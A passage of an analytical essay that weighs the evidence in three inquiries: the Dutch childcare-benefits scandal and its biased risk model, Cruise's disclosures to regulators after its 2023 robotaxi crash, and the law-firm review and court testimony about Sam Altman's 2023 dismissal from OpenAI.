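The committee's eight members, listed by its chairman in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020), each came from a different party or group, and one belonged to the prime minister's party. They weren't neutral in every respect, since one of them, Renske Leijten, had co-sponsored a motion in 2019 to halt debt collection from affected parents. This mix of parties probably helped the report more than neutrality would have, because no large party could dismiss it as the work of opponents.

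Sworn testimony helped the committee test documents. An August 2019 memo recorded that Manon Leijten, the finance ministry's top official, had decided against pausing debt collection in other fraud cases. She testified that she had never made such a decision and had no power to, and that a colleague had thought they had heard her make it. The committee printed both the memo's account and hers.

Sworn testimony was much less useful for establishing what ministers had known. In 2015 senior tax officials noted that they should tell politicians about the "dilemma" of harming innocent parents. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared, with no record of what they had done about it. Eric Wiebes, the responsible state secretary (a junior minister), testified that he could not remember being told. Putting witnesses under oath discourages lying, but it doesn't help them remember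 or show whether they have really forgotten. The committee concluded that Wiebes's predecessor, Frans Weekers, had not known about several of the harshest practices, a finding that seems to rest largely on his own word.

The people under investigation accepted the report. Within a week, two state secretaries called the picture it gave "shocking" in *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020). In the debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the speaker for the prime minister's party called the conclusions clear and then said that an MP would want to know who had done this and why.

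### The Palmen memo

The committee also reconstructed the route of a single memo. In November 2016 the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, announced an investigation into CAF 11. Toeslagen's managers asked Sandra Palmen, their new coordinator for technical and legal questions, to look into the case. After four months she sent them the memo, dated 13 March 2017.

Five days earlier the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had ruled against Toeslagen in one of the CAF 11 cases. Palmen wrote that Toeslagen had acted reprehensibly by stopping benefits on the wrong legal ground, repeatedly asking for the same evidence, and leaving objections unanswered for two years. She advised the managers to uphold the complaint from the parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, and to offer compensation.

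The management team discussed the memo the next day, but only as a matter of process. It invited González Pérez to talks and asked her for more paperwork. She broke off the talks and contacted an MP, Pieter Omtzigt. That September, Wiebes told parliament there was no sign that parents had suffered needless harm. Nobody had told him about the memo, and he later testified under oath that his answer had been idiotic.

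| Date | What happened to the memo |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Managers discuss it, but it never enters the archive of their meetings |
| 5 June 2019 | Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, receives a factsheet that draws on it, but not the memo itself |
| Summer 2019 | A new set of factsheets omits it |
| 2019 | An official advisory committee on the scandal does not receive it |
| 9 March 2020 | Government auditors receive it three days before they publish, and do not mention it |
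| 20 October 2020 | Parliament receives it at Omtzigt's request, without its most important passages |
| 4 December 2020 | Parliament receives the full text, after the committee reads the legal advice aloud at a hearing |

The committee could not establish who removed the reference from the factsheets. The official then in charge of Toeslagen testified that she saw no need to pass the memo up, because the court and the Ombudsman had already reported on the case. That explanation has some merit, but the memo added proof that Toeslagen's own expert had told its managers they were in the wrong more than two years before the government agreed to compensate anyone.

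### Amnesty and the second parliamentary inquiry

Amnesty International could not compel anyone to hand over evidence, and its *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) relied heavily on documents that others had made public. Amnesty broadly agreed with the regulator about what the model had done but disagreed about the legal category. It called the use of nationality in the model racial profiling, whereas the regulator had found too little evidence that nationality stood in for race or ethnic origin, and had noted that Toeslagen held no data on either.

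Amnesty also warned that a self-learning model can reinforce its own bias. If staff check more foreign applicants, they will find more errors among them, and those cases may then become training examples.

Late in 2021 the government published details of the model at parliament's request. An April 2022 analysis of those details found that an indicator the regulator's report had not covered, the age of a person's citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. People who move to the Netherlands as adults get their numbers later in life than people born there. Removing the citizenship indicator in 2018 had therefore not ended the model's discriminatory effect.

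A second parliamentary committee spent two years on a full inquiry into fraud policy and published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law") in February 2024. Unlike the first committee, it examined the model. According to the summary in *Resultaten van het onderzoek*, it found that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also found that Toeslagen had built the model to find applications likely to contain errors, then used it as though it detected fraud.

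### Was it the algorithm or the policy?

Some accounts blame the scandal mainly on a discriminatory algorithm, and others on the all-or-nothing rule, the political pressure to catch fraudsters, and the courts. Both describe real failures, but those failures caused different harms.

| Harm | What best explains it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a check | The model's indicators | Scorecards and the 2022 analysis |
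| Applicants waited for payment during a check | Selection, by the model or by other means | Toeslagen's procedures |
| A small error led to a year's repayment | The all-or-nothing rule | It applied however Toeslagen had selected the case |
| Parents could not get an affordable payment plan | The "intent or gross negligence" label | The 94% error rate in the sample |
| Whole groups lost their benefit at once | The fraud team's approach | CAF cases began with tips about providers |

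In 2009 the government's lawyer told Toeslagen that it should assess each parent individually and had room to reclaim less than the full amount, though he thought the strict, all-or-nothing reading could be defended in court. Toeslagen chose the strict reading. The Council of State upheld it for years and did not reverse itself until October 2019.

The CAF 11 families would probably still have lost their benefit without the model, because their case began with suspicions about their childminding agency. The tax authority said it never used the model to choose CAF cases, although it sometimes added risk scores to a tip it had already received. Without the all-or-nothing rule, a parent whom the model selected over a missing signature would probably have owed little or nothing.

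By January 2024, the government had recognised more than 30,000 people as victims of the scandal. About 5,500 of them, fewer than one in five, were among the just over 80,000 people whom the model had selected. Even for those 5,500, the overlap does not prove that selection by the model caused the harm.

The benefits agency compared people selected by the model with people selected in other ways. For childcare benefit, it drew 600 files from each group, including 100 that it had picked because the applicants were recognised victims. Among the remaining 500 files in each group, the number of victims was almost the same, at 146 and 145. The agency concluded that there was no sign that staff had treated people selected by the model more harshly.

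That is good evidence on a narrow question. But the comparison can't show whether selection by the model made a bad outcome more likely, because the agency had deliberately filled both groups with equal numbers of people whose benefit it had stopped, cut, left alone or raised. Toeslagen had also picked out the other group as high-risk, because its members received large benefits, so similar treatment might mean that both groups fared badly. In both groups, for instance, staff seldom sent the legally required reminder before stopping a benefit.

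Among people whose childcare benefit had been stopped, staff marked 91 out of 100 of the model's selections for manual checks on any future application, compared with 51 out of 100 in the other group. This difference deserves more attention than the agency gave it, although few of the marks led to new demands for evidence. The agency carried out the study itself, and two outside professors validated the design and results.

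The policy was the main cause of the ruinous debts. The model discriminated in selecting people for checks, and some families probably became subject to the policy because it selected them. Nobody can determine how many, because the agency cannot reconstruct why the model selected each person.

### What followed

Snel resigned in December 2019. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, four weeks after *Ongekend onrecht* was published. Rutte won the election that March and remained prime minister.

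Toeslagen stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. It abandoned it for good in July 2020 because the model did not comply with privacy law. The finance ministry's state secretary reminded parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) that the ministry had accepted the regulator's conclusions. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for using nationality data, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 over an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

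Compensation has been slow. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000, but parents with larger losses have often waited years for a full assessment, and courts have imposed penalties on the government for missing its deadlines. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. When Palmen became the state secretary in charge of the compensation scheme in December 2024, the government had still not decided whether people should receive anything specifically because the model had selected them.

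## The Cruise robotaxi crash in San Francisco, 2023: a dispute over what regulators were shown

Dutch investigators had to trace what officials knew over many years. In San Francisco, much of the argument was about one video call.

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), struck a woman whom another car had just hit. The taxi stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. The crash raised separate questions about how the car came to drag her and what Cruise told the authorities about it over the following days.

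California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. The DMV said the video Cruise showed its officials on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the car's later movement from another agency. Cruise replied the same day that it had shared the full video.

A day later, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in January, along with a redacted technical report by the engineering firm Exponent.

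### What the car did

A Nissan hit the woman at about 9:29 p.m. as she crossed 5th Street against the signal, throwing her into the next lane, and its driver fled. The Cruise car, travelling at about 19 mph, began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her. It ran over her, stopped after 1.8 seconds, and less than a tenth of a second later pulled forward at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent attributed the second movement to the software misclassifying the collision as a side impact, which made the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error kept the software from identifying the lane correctly. The car stopped because of a mismatch in its wheel speeds, not because it had detected a person underneath. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without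 checking.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided the first impact. When Cruise released the reports, it said that the car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent wrote only that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Exponent's own figures seem to show that the car could have avoided it. To miss her, the car had to start braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, and the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before it. A car that braked as soon as it detected the Nissan hitting her would have had about two seconds to spare. A human driver, with a typical reaction time of two to three seconds, probably could not have stopped.

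Exponent counted the car's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter its lane as a contributing factor. But most of its analysis of what the software perceived just before the impact is redacted, so outsiders cannot see how the firm reached its more cautious conclusion.

### Who saw what

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors. They used staff messages to establish, almost to the minute, when the company learned what had happened. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineer, Matt Wood, posted evidence of the car's second movement in a chat channel with 77 employees. Managers discussed the dragging at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45. At 6:28, staff received a link to the "full video", a 45-second recording from nine cameras. Cruise first briefed officials later that morning.

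| When | Audience | What Cruise showed or said |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Oct, 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's Office | Wood plays the full video twice, with connection problems; no Cruise employee raises the dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator | The video keeps freezing, and Wood pauses it after the impact without restarting it; no Cruise employee raises the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | The two sides dispute which video Wood plays and how much of it officials see; no Cruise employee explains the dragging |
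| About 12:30 p.m. | State utilities commission, by telephone | Cruise's representative omits the dragging; the two sides dispute whether he offers the video |
| 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | Cruise sends the full video, which NHTSA had requested |
| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | Cruise files its one-day crash report, which omits the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | The full video plays properly; officials ask about the movement and Cruise confirms it |
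| 10 Oct | NHTSA | Cruise's ten-day report repeats the omission |
| 13 Oct | DMV | Cruise shows a different edit, then uploads the full video |
| 19 Oct | State utilities commission | Cruise sends the full video; its written answers mention pulling over but not the dragging |
| 3 Nov | NHTSA | Cruise's updated report mentions the dragging for the first time |

Two of these times are uncertain. Quinn Emanuel's report puts the Mayor's Office meeting at 9:05 in one place and 10:05 in another. The later time fits better, because Wood seems to have been preparing for the NHTSA meeting at 9:05. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the agency's September 2024 settlement with Cruise, dates the ten-day report to 11 October.

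Cruise was less open with the press. Its staff were still telling reporters well into the afternoon of 3 October that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, and showing them a video that ended there. They had drafted the statement before they knew about the dragging, but kept using it after senior communications staff knew about it. One employee wrote that leaders were "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". This is the report's clearest evidence that Cruise gave out information senior staff knew was false.

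### How Quinn Emanuel reconciled the accounts

Of the Cruise employees who recalled which video Wood had shown the DMV, all but one said it was the full one. The other agreed with the DMV that it was not. A forensic examination of Wood's computer could not establish which video was played. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood had probably played the full video, or tried to. It also concluded that a poor connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end, in which case both sides could be telling the truth.

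The evidence for this is fairly good. Wood apologised to a colleague for "bandwidth issues" straight after the 3 October meeting, three weeks before the suspension. When Cruise showed the DMV a six-camera edit on 13 October, an official reportedly objected that this was not the video they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. That suggests the full video was on screen at the first meeting, but not that it played to the end. However, the agenda for that meeting linked to a 12-second clip that stopped before the Cruise car hit the woman, and the meeting notes did not mention connection problems.

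The lawyers called the choice of video "really beside the point", because Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging in words. They criticised the company's plan to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. They also blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a fixation on correcting news reports that had left out the Nissan. The paralegal who drafted the one-day report said he had not known about the dragging.

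Quinn Emanuel's most contestable finding is that the evidence "does not establish" that Cruise employees set out to mislead regulators. Cruise had sent the full video to NHTSA and played it to city officials on the same day, and the lawyers thought it implausible that the company would do this while trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

That is a good argument against a coordinated cover-up, but a much weaker one against the possibility that some employees hoped nobody would ask. Notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting record a senior lawyer's view that the car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly". After the meeting, another Cruise lawyer wrote that it had gone "as well as it could", but that the video had cut out before the car moved again. He added that Cruise would send NHTSA the complete recording and expected questions about it. Both lawyers then received the draft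 one-day report for approval, and Cruise submitted it to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging. Employees also gave second-hand accounts of a colleague saying Cruise was lucky the DMV had not asked.

San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA), whose officials attended the 3:30 meeting, objected to treating that meeting as evidence of good faith. The agency also called the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports neither accurate nor complete in its *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC’s Offer* (2024), though it gave few examples. Its objection about the meeting is persuasive, because Cruise's team did not raise the dragging there either, and two of the team's four members had never seen the full video. The dragging came to light at the meeting because the video connection worked and the officials asked about it.

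### What regulators and prosecutors established

| Authority | Position on disclosure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| DMV, October 2023 | Cruise failed to disclose the second movement on 3 October | Suspension of driverless permits |
| State utilities commission, June 2024 | Cruise withheld information for 15 days | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | Two crash reports omitted material facts that Cruise knew | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
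| Justice Department, November 2024 | Cruise filed a false report, intending to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation | $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement |

The California Public Utilities Commission did not have to prove intent. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) explains that a company can break the commission's rules by leaving out essential facts, whatever its motive. The ruling also called Cruise's public claim that it had "proactively shared information" misleading. Quinn Emanuel's remit included that allegation, but the firm did not state in its conclusions whether the claim was misleading.

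A commission analyst swore that Cruise's representative did not offer to show the video when he telephoned on 3 October. The representative told the law firm Quinn Emanuel that he did. The firm found two internal exchanges that supported him, but one was his own statement and the other came from a colleague who apparently wasn't on the call, so both may rest on his word alone. The commission could act without resolving this because he agreed that he had not mentioned the dragging. The commission's ruling relies on the DMV's suspension order for what happened in the crash, so it does not independently confirm the DMV's account.

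Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. In the commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), the judge asked why Cruise should not instead pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days. He also refused mediation because Cruise was the only party and had no one to negotiate with. Cruise paid the full $112,500, the maximum allowed, according to Claims Journal (2024).

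NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed both incomplete reports, whereas Quinn Emanuel emphasised misread rules and an unsupervised paralegal. The settlement also covered other crashes, while Quinn Emanuel had examined only the October one. Cruise had reviewed its earlier reports and found four that needed more detail about the incident and the automated system. Those crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries, but the incomplete reports make it harder to blame the omission of the dragging on the confusion of one night.

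In its announcement, NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested from Cruise. Cruise had sent that video about an hour before filing the one-day report, so omitting the dragging from the report was unlikely to hide it from NHTSA for long.

### An admitted statement of facts

The criminal case ended in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but hold off pursuing it, and the company admits the facts and accepts conditions. If Cruise broke the agreement during the three years, prosecutors could proceed with the case.

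According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The agreed facts largely match Quinn Emanuel's account of the NHTSA meeting, including the technical difficulties. The department's summary is less detailed in places and does not mention that Wood paused the video.

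The two accounts of intent differ seriously, but they don't quite contradict each other. Quinn Emanuel mainly examined whether employees had meant to deceive officials in meetings. The charge concerned a written report and the company as a whole, and an intent to "influence" an investigation is broader than an intent to deceive. The department's summary also doesn't say whose intent it was or what evidence proved it. Still, someone who read only Quinn Emanuel's report would conclude that Cruise had blundered without improper intent, although Cruise admitted improper intent ten months later.

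Prosecutors had already used this method with GM, Cruise's parent. In 2015, the Justice Department announced that GM had admitted, in a detailed statement of facts, that it failed to disclose a safety defect to NHTSA. Uber signed a similar document with the San Francisco prosecutors who later handled the Cruise case. In that agreement, which the Justice Department published, Uber accepts responsibility for the acts of its officers and employees described in the statement of facts. This makes it hard for a company to blame a rogue employee later. Such agreements also commonly bar the company from publicly contradicting the statement.

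An admission like Cruise's creates a record that the accused party can no longer easily dispute, which neither the DMV's order nor Quinn Emanuel's report could provide. But that record is negotiated and covers only what the charge requires. A company may admit to a charge because a trial would cost more than the fine. Cruise's admission about its report to NHTSA does not establish what DMV officials saw on their screens. A company's admission also does not settle whether individuals are guilty. Prosecutors pursued Uber's former chief security officer, for example, in a separate case.

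### What Cruise's own investigation was worth

Cruise called the results "third-party findings", but Quinn Emanuel described its work as "an internal review" for its clients, Cruise and GM. Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that Cruise paid for the review and that GM hoped admitting its failings would help return the cars to the road.

The firm's access was still valuable. Cruise gave it all the documents it asked for, and the published report quotes private messages that embarrassed the company. Cruise also waived legal privilege over its in-house lawyers' communications about the crash from the month after it happened. The report includes so much of the evidence that readers can use it to dispute the firm's conclusions. Nobody could do that with the law-firm review of Sam Altman's dismissal at OpenAI, which was not published.

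Cruise had reasons other than candour to publish the report. It told the utilities commission on 5 January 2024 that it would publish the findings, and a week later the judge ordered it to file the report and provide a witness who knew its contents. Prosecutors later listed the publication among their reasons for agreeing to defer prosecution.

Cruise's interests as the client are easiest to see in what the investigations covered. Quinn Emanuel left the safety of Cruise's cars and operations to the engineering firm Exponent, which excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture from its review. As a result, neither firm examined how well Cruise managed risk, which had been central to the federal investigation of the Tempe crash.

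The report's criticism may be accurate, but it also suited Cruise, which was presenting regulators with new management. Much of the senior leadership that Quinn Emanuel faulted had left by the time the report appeared. The firm also credited GM, one of its clients, with urging Cruise to correct its crash report. Luu, who published a condensed version of the report, thinks the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies and probably more open than at most large ones. If so, replacing the managers would not be enough to change it.

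A finding of deliberate deception would have damaged Quinn Emanuel's client the most. When the firm's findings came out, the Justice Department was already investigating (Liedtke, 2024), as was the Securities and Exchange Commission (IoT World Today, *Cruise Under DOJ Investigation Following Published Report on Self-Driving Taxi Accident*). There is no evidence that the firm softened its conclusion for this reason, but the official outcome differs most from its report on the question of intent.

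Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, and sometimes accepted employees' accounts of what they had known. The vice-president for government affairs said that she was unaware of the dragging before the first briefing, but she was on the attendance list for the 6:00 a.m. meeting where staff discussed it. More than 100 people attended, so she may have missed that part, but the firm stated as fact in its conclusions that she did not know.

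Cruise also laid off 24% of its workforce while the investigation was under way. Quinn Emanuel learned only after the layoffs of two remote operators whose accounts, in notes from an earlier internal interview, suggested they had noticed the movement on the night of the crash. One declined to speak to the firm and the other did not reply, and it had no power to compel them.

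## The dismissal of Sam Altman, 2023: an unpublished review and the evidence that came out in court

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hired a law firm to review its board's November 2023 dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman. Unlike Cruise, which published its law firm's report, OpenAI published only a summary of about 400 words. Much of the detail became public only because Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a rival AI company, sued OpenAI.

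The dispute is about oversight, in particular whether Altman gave accurate information to the directors who were supposed to supervise him. It did not involve a malfunction in any AI system.

### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match humans in any subject, benefits everyone. It restructured in 2019 to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation. Most directors were independent and held no equity in the company.

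Altman was one of OpenAI's six directors. The others were Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chairman; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman on 16 November. In a statement that OpenAI (2023) posted the next day, the board said, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

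Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman, resigned in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, but within three days the board had replaced her with an outsider. Microsoft, a major investor, offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff, and more than 750 of them threatened to leave. On 21 November, after what Fortune (2023) called a "whirlwind five days", OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

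*Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that Musk's lawyer later questioned whether the nonprofit's board could really dismiss an executive. The board had that authority, but it could not uphold Altman's dismissal once the staff had somewhere else to work.

The board's vague statement invited guesses, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) had added "potential reasons" to its story by that evening. Four explanations have lasted:

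- Candour was the board's own explanation, and former directors repeated it under oath in 2026.
- Safety was a popular theory online, where people suspected that the directors had learned of something dangerous in OpenAI's research.
- Personal conflict is closest to the view of Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, who called the episode "simply a breakdown in trust". OpenAI's lawyers later asked witnesses about Toner's differences with Altman.
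- Commercial pressure is Musk's theme. He accuses Altman and Brockman of putting money before the mission.

More than one of these could be true. A chief executive might tell directors too little about safety because he is in a hurry to release a product, and they might then stop trusting him.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, formed a committee to oversee a review. OpenAI (2023) announced that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. The firm started in December 2023 and finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the former board's advisers.

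WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons, but that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that the board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

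None of this settles whether Altman had been candid. The directors could have reported their belief accurately and still been wrong about him. WilmerHale's finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" does not rule out a serious lie, because a board with broad discretion can dismiss a chief executive for much less than conduct that leaves it no choice, and OpenAI did not publish the standard that WilmerHale applied. The board also claimed that it had followed "a deliberative review process", which is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding that there was no full inquiry.

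OpenAI did not publish the evidence, a list of the witnesses, or WilmerHale's view of each allegation against Altman. Outsiders can't be sure that a full written report exists. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) refers to a report that the lawyers submitted, but OpenAI's summary mentions only briefings to the committee.

The committee's independence is also open to question. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and they later recommended that the board endorse his return. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but that he was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman, but he was on the board that unanimously backed Altman after the review. The review may have changed D'Angelo's mind, or he may have decided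 that the company needed stability.

A forum post from March 2024, *An OA update*, repeats a claim that the investigators offered witnesses no confidentiality and looked only at the firing. OpenAI's summary describes a wider scope that included management issues WilmerHale identified itself. The confidentiality claim comes from an unnamed source and is unconfirmed. It would matter if true, because employees would have been giving evidence about a man who was once again their boss.

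OpenAI then added three directors, returned Altman to the board, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Field lists Altman's stake in OpenAI's startup fund among the subjects he allegedly misled the board about, so the policy change may be a response to that allegation, but it could equally be a routine update.

### What Sutskever said under oath

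Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a business. The dismissal had little to do with this claim, and Lopatto (2026), who covered the closing arguments, thought Musk's lawyer Steven Molo never convincingly connected the two. But a magistrate judge had ruled the dismissal relevant, and Musk's side used it to attack Altman's honesty. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

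Sutskever gave sworn pretrial testimony on 1 October 2025. The public copy, *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, shows that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He thought they should dismiss Altman and had been considering it for at least a year. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

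OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then asked where the memo's contents came from. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo also alleged that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never checked with that executive. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

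He called the board's process "rushed". The memo had suggested that directors talk to several employees, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. His account supports WilmerHale's finding that the board did not conduct a full inquiry.

### Did the board learn of ChatGPT from Twitter?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of the release from Twitter. She gave a similar account under oath in May 2026, saying she had found out from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial.

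Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, corroborated the complaint. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for a Musk company and is the mother of four of his children, but she does not seem to have simply said what suited him, since OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that even she could not back his story.

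There is therefore good evidence that management left at least some directors uninformed about ChatGPT's release. This cannot be said of the whole board, because Altman was on it himself. It is still unknown whether he deliberately kept the release from the others. Toner testified that the news did not surprise her, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Her testimony makes it less likely that he hid ChatGPT deliberately, but it also supports the board's wider complaint about him.

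### Did Altman misreport legal advice about a safety review?

In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed approval from OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviews models before release. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he knew of this only from Murati. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

Murati's own deposition, which the court played on 6 May 2026, is better evidence. She testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department saw no need for a review. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, she had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the department, and confirmed that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

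The memo and the testimony are not independent sources, because both come from Murati. Her testimony, given under threat of perjury, does confirm that Sutskever had passed on her complaint. But she called the discrepancy a "misalignment" between Altman and Kwon, which leaves room for an honest mistake. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" with the board and testified that he "was not trying to deceive" it. Kwon's recollection would help to establish what the legal advice was. Even if Altman did lie, he lied to Murati, so this episode alone would not prove that he misled the board.

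### Was Murati behind the dismissal?

In March 2024 the New York Times reported that Murati had approached the board with concerns about Altman in the weeks before his dismissal, as Isaac (2024) announced on Twitter. The report was a surprise because she had been the first to sign the employees' letter against the board.

The sworn evidence corroborates much of the report. Sutskever confirmed that Murati supplied the screenshots, and Toner testified that the directors' conversations with Murati had been "a significant factor" in their decision. A document from September 2022 shows that Murati had complained about Altman's management, apparently to Altman himself, more than a year before the dismissal.

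But Toner also testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). That contradicts any version in which Murati started it. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Her text messages from that weekend fit this account. In one, she told Altman she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could "help undo this".

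Toner's interpretation was harsher. She said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The messages can't show what Murati had wanted before the dismissal, because by the time she wrote them she feared the company would collapse.

### Safety, conflict or money

The same evidence helps test WilmerHale's finding that the decision did not arise from safety concerns. Murati described her own criticisms as "completely management related". Toner said there had been "no one single cause", and spoke of Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. But TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the firing, and Sutskever testified that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to developing AI safely.

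WilmerHale was probably right that the directors were not alarmed by a particular product. But the finding is misleading, because several of their complaints were about what Altman had told people about releases and safety reviews. If directors can't trust what they are told about safety reviews, they have a safety problem, even if they describe it as a problem of trust.

There was personal conflict too. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever recalled it, criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. This could have given Toner a grievance, but it does not explain Sutskever's vote, because he disapproved of her article and had wanted Altman out since long before it appeared.

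The evidence for commercial pressure is weaker. In her 2022 document, Murati complained that the company's top goal was to generate $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not mind how it did so. Nothing in the public testimony ties that complaint directly to the board's vote.

### What the lawsuit settled

OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she said there was so much evidence for the verdict that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

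The jurors answered questions only about the time limit, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes. They decided nothing about the charitable trust or Altman's candour in 2023. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and no ruling appears to be public yet.

The case still gave the public far more evidence than WilmerHale's review did. Musk's lawyers could compel testimony and documents from people who had said little for two years. Cross-examination showed how much of Sutskever's memo was hearsay, which someone who read only the memo might have missed. At Sutskever's 2025 deposition, his lawyer instructed him not to put a value on his stake in OpenAI, but at the trial he estimated it at about $7 billion. A stake of that size gives him a reason to protect the company,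 so his testimony against Altman deserves more weight.

However, the lawyers chose their questions to win a case. When Eddy questioned him, Sutskever recalled that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic in the days after the dismissal, and that Toner had been the most supportive. He did not know which side had proposed it. His account helps OpenAI by suggesting that Toner favoured a competitor, but the talks took place after the dismissal and do not explain it. Lawyers also do not receive documents they fail to request. Sutskever had written a similar memo about Brockman, and his lawyer said that Musk's side had known about it and never asked for it.

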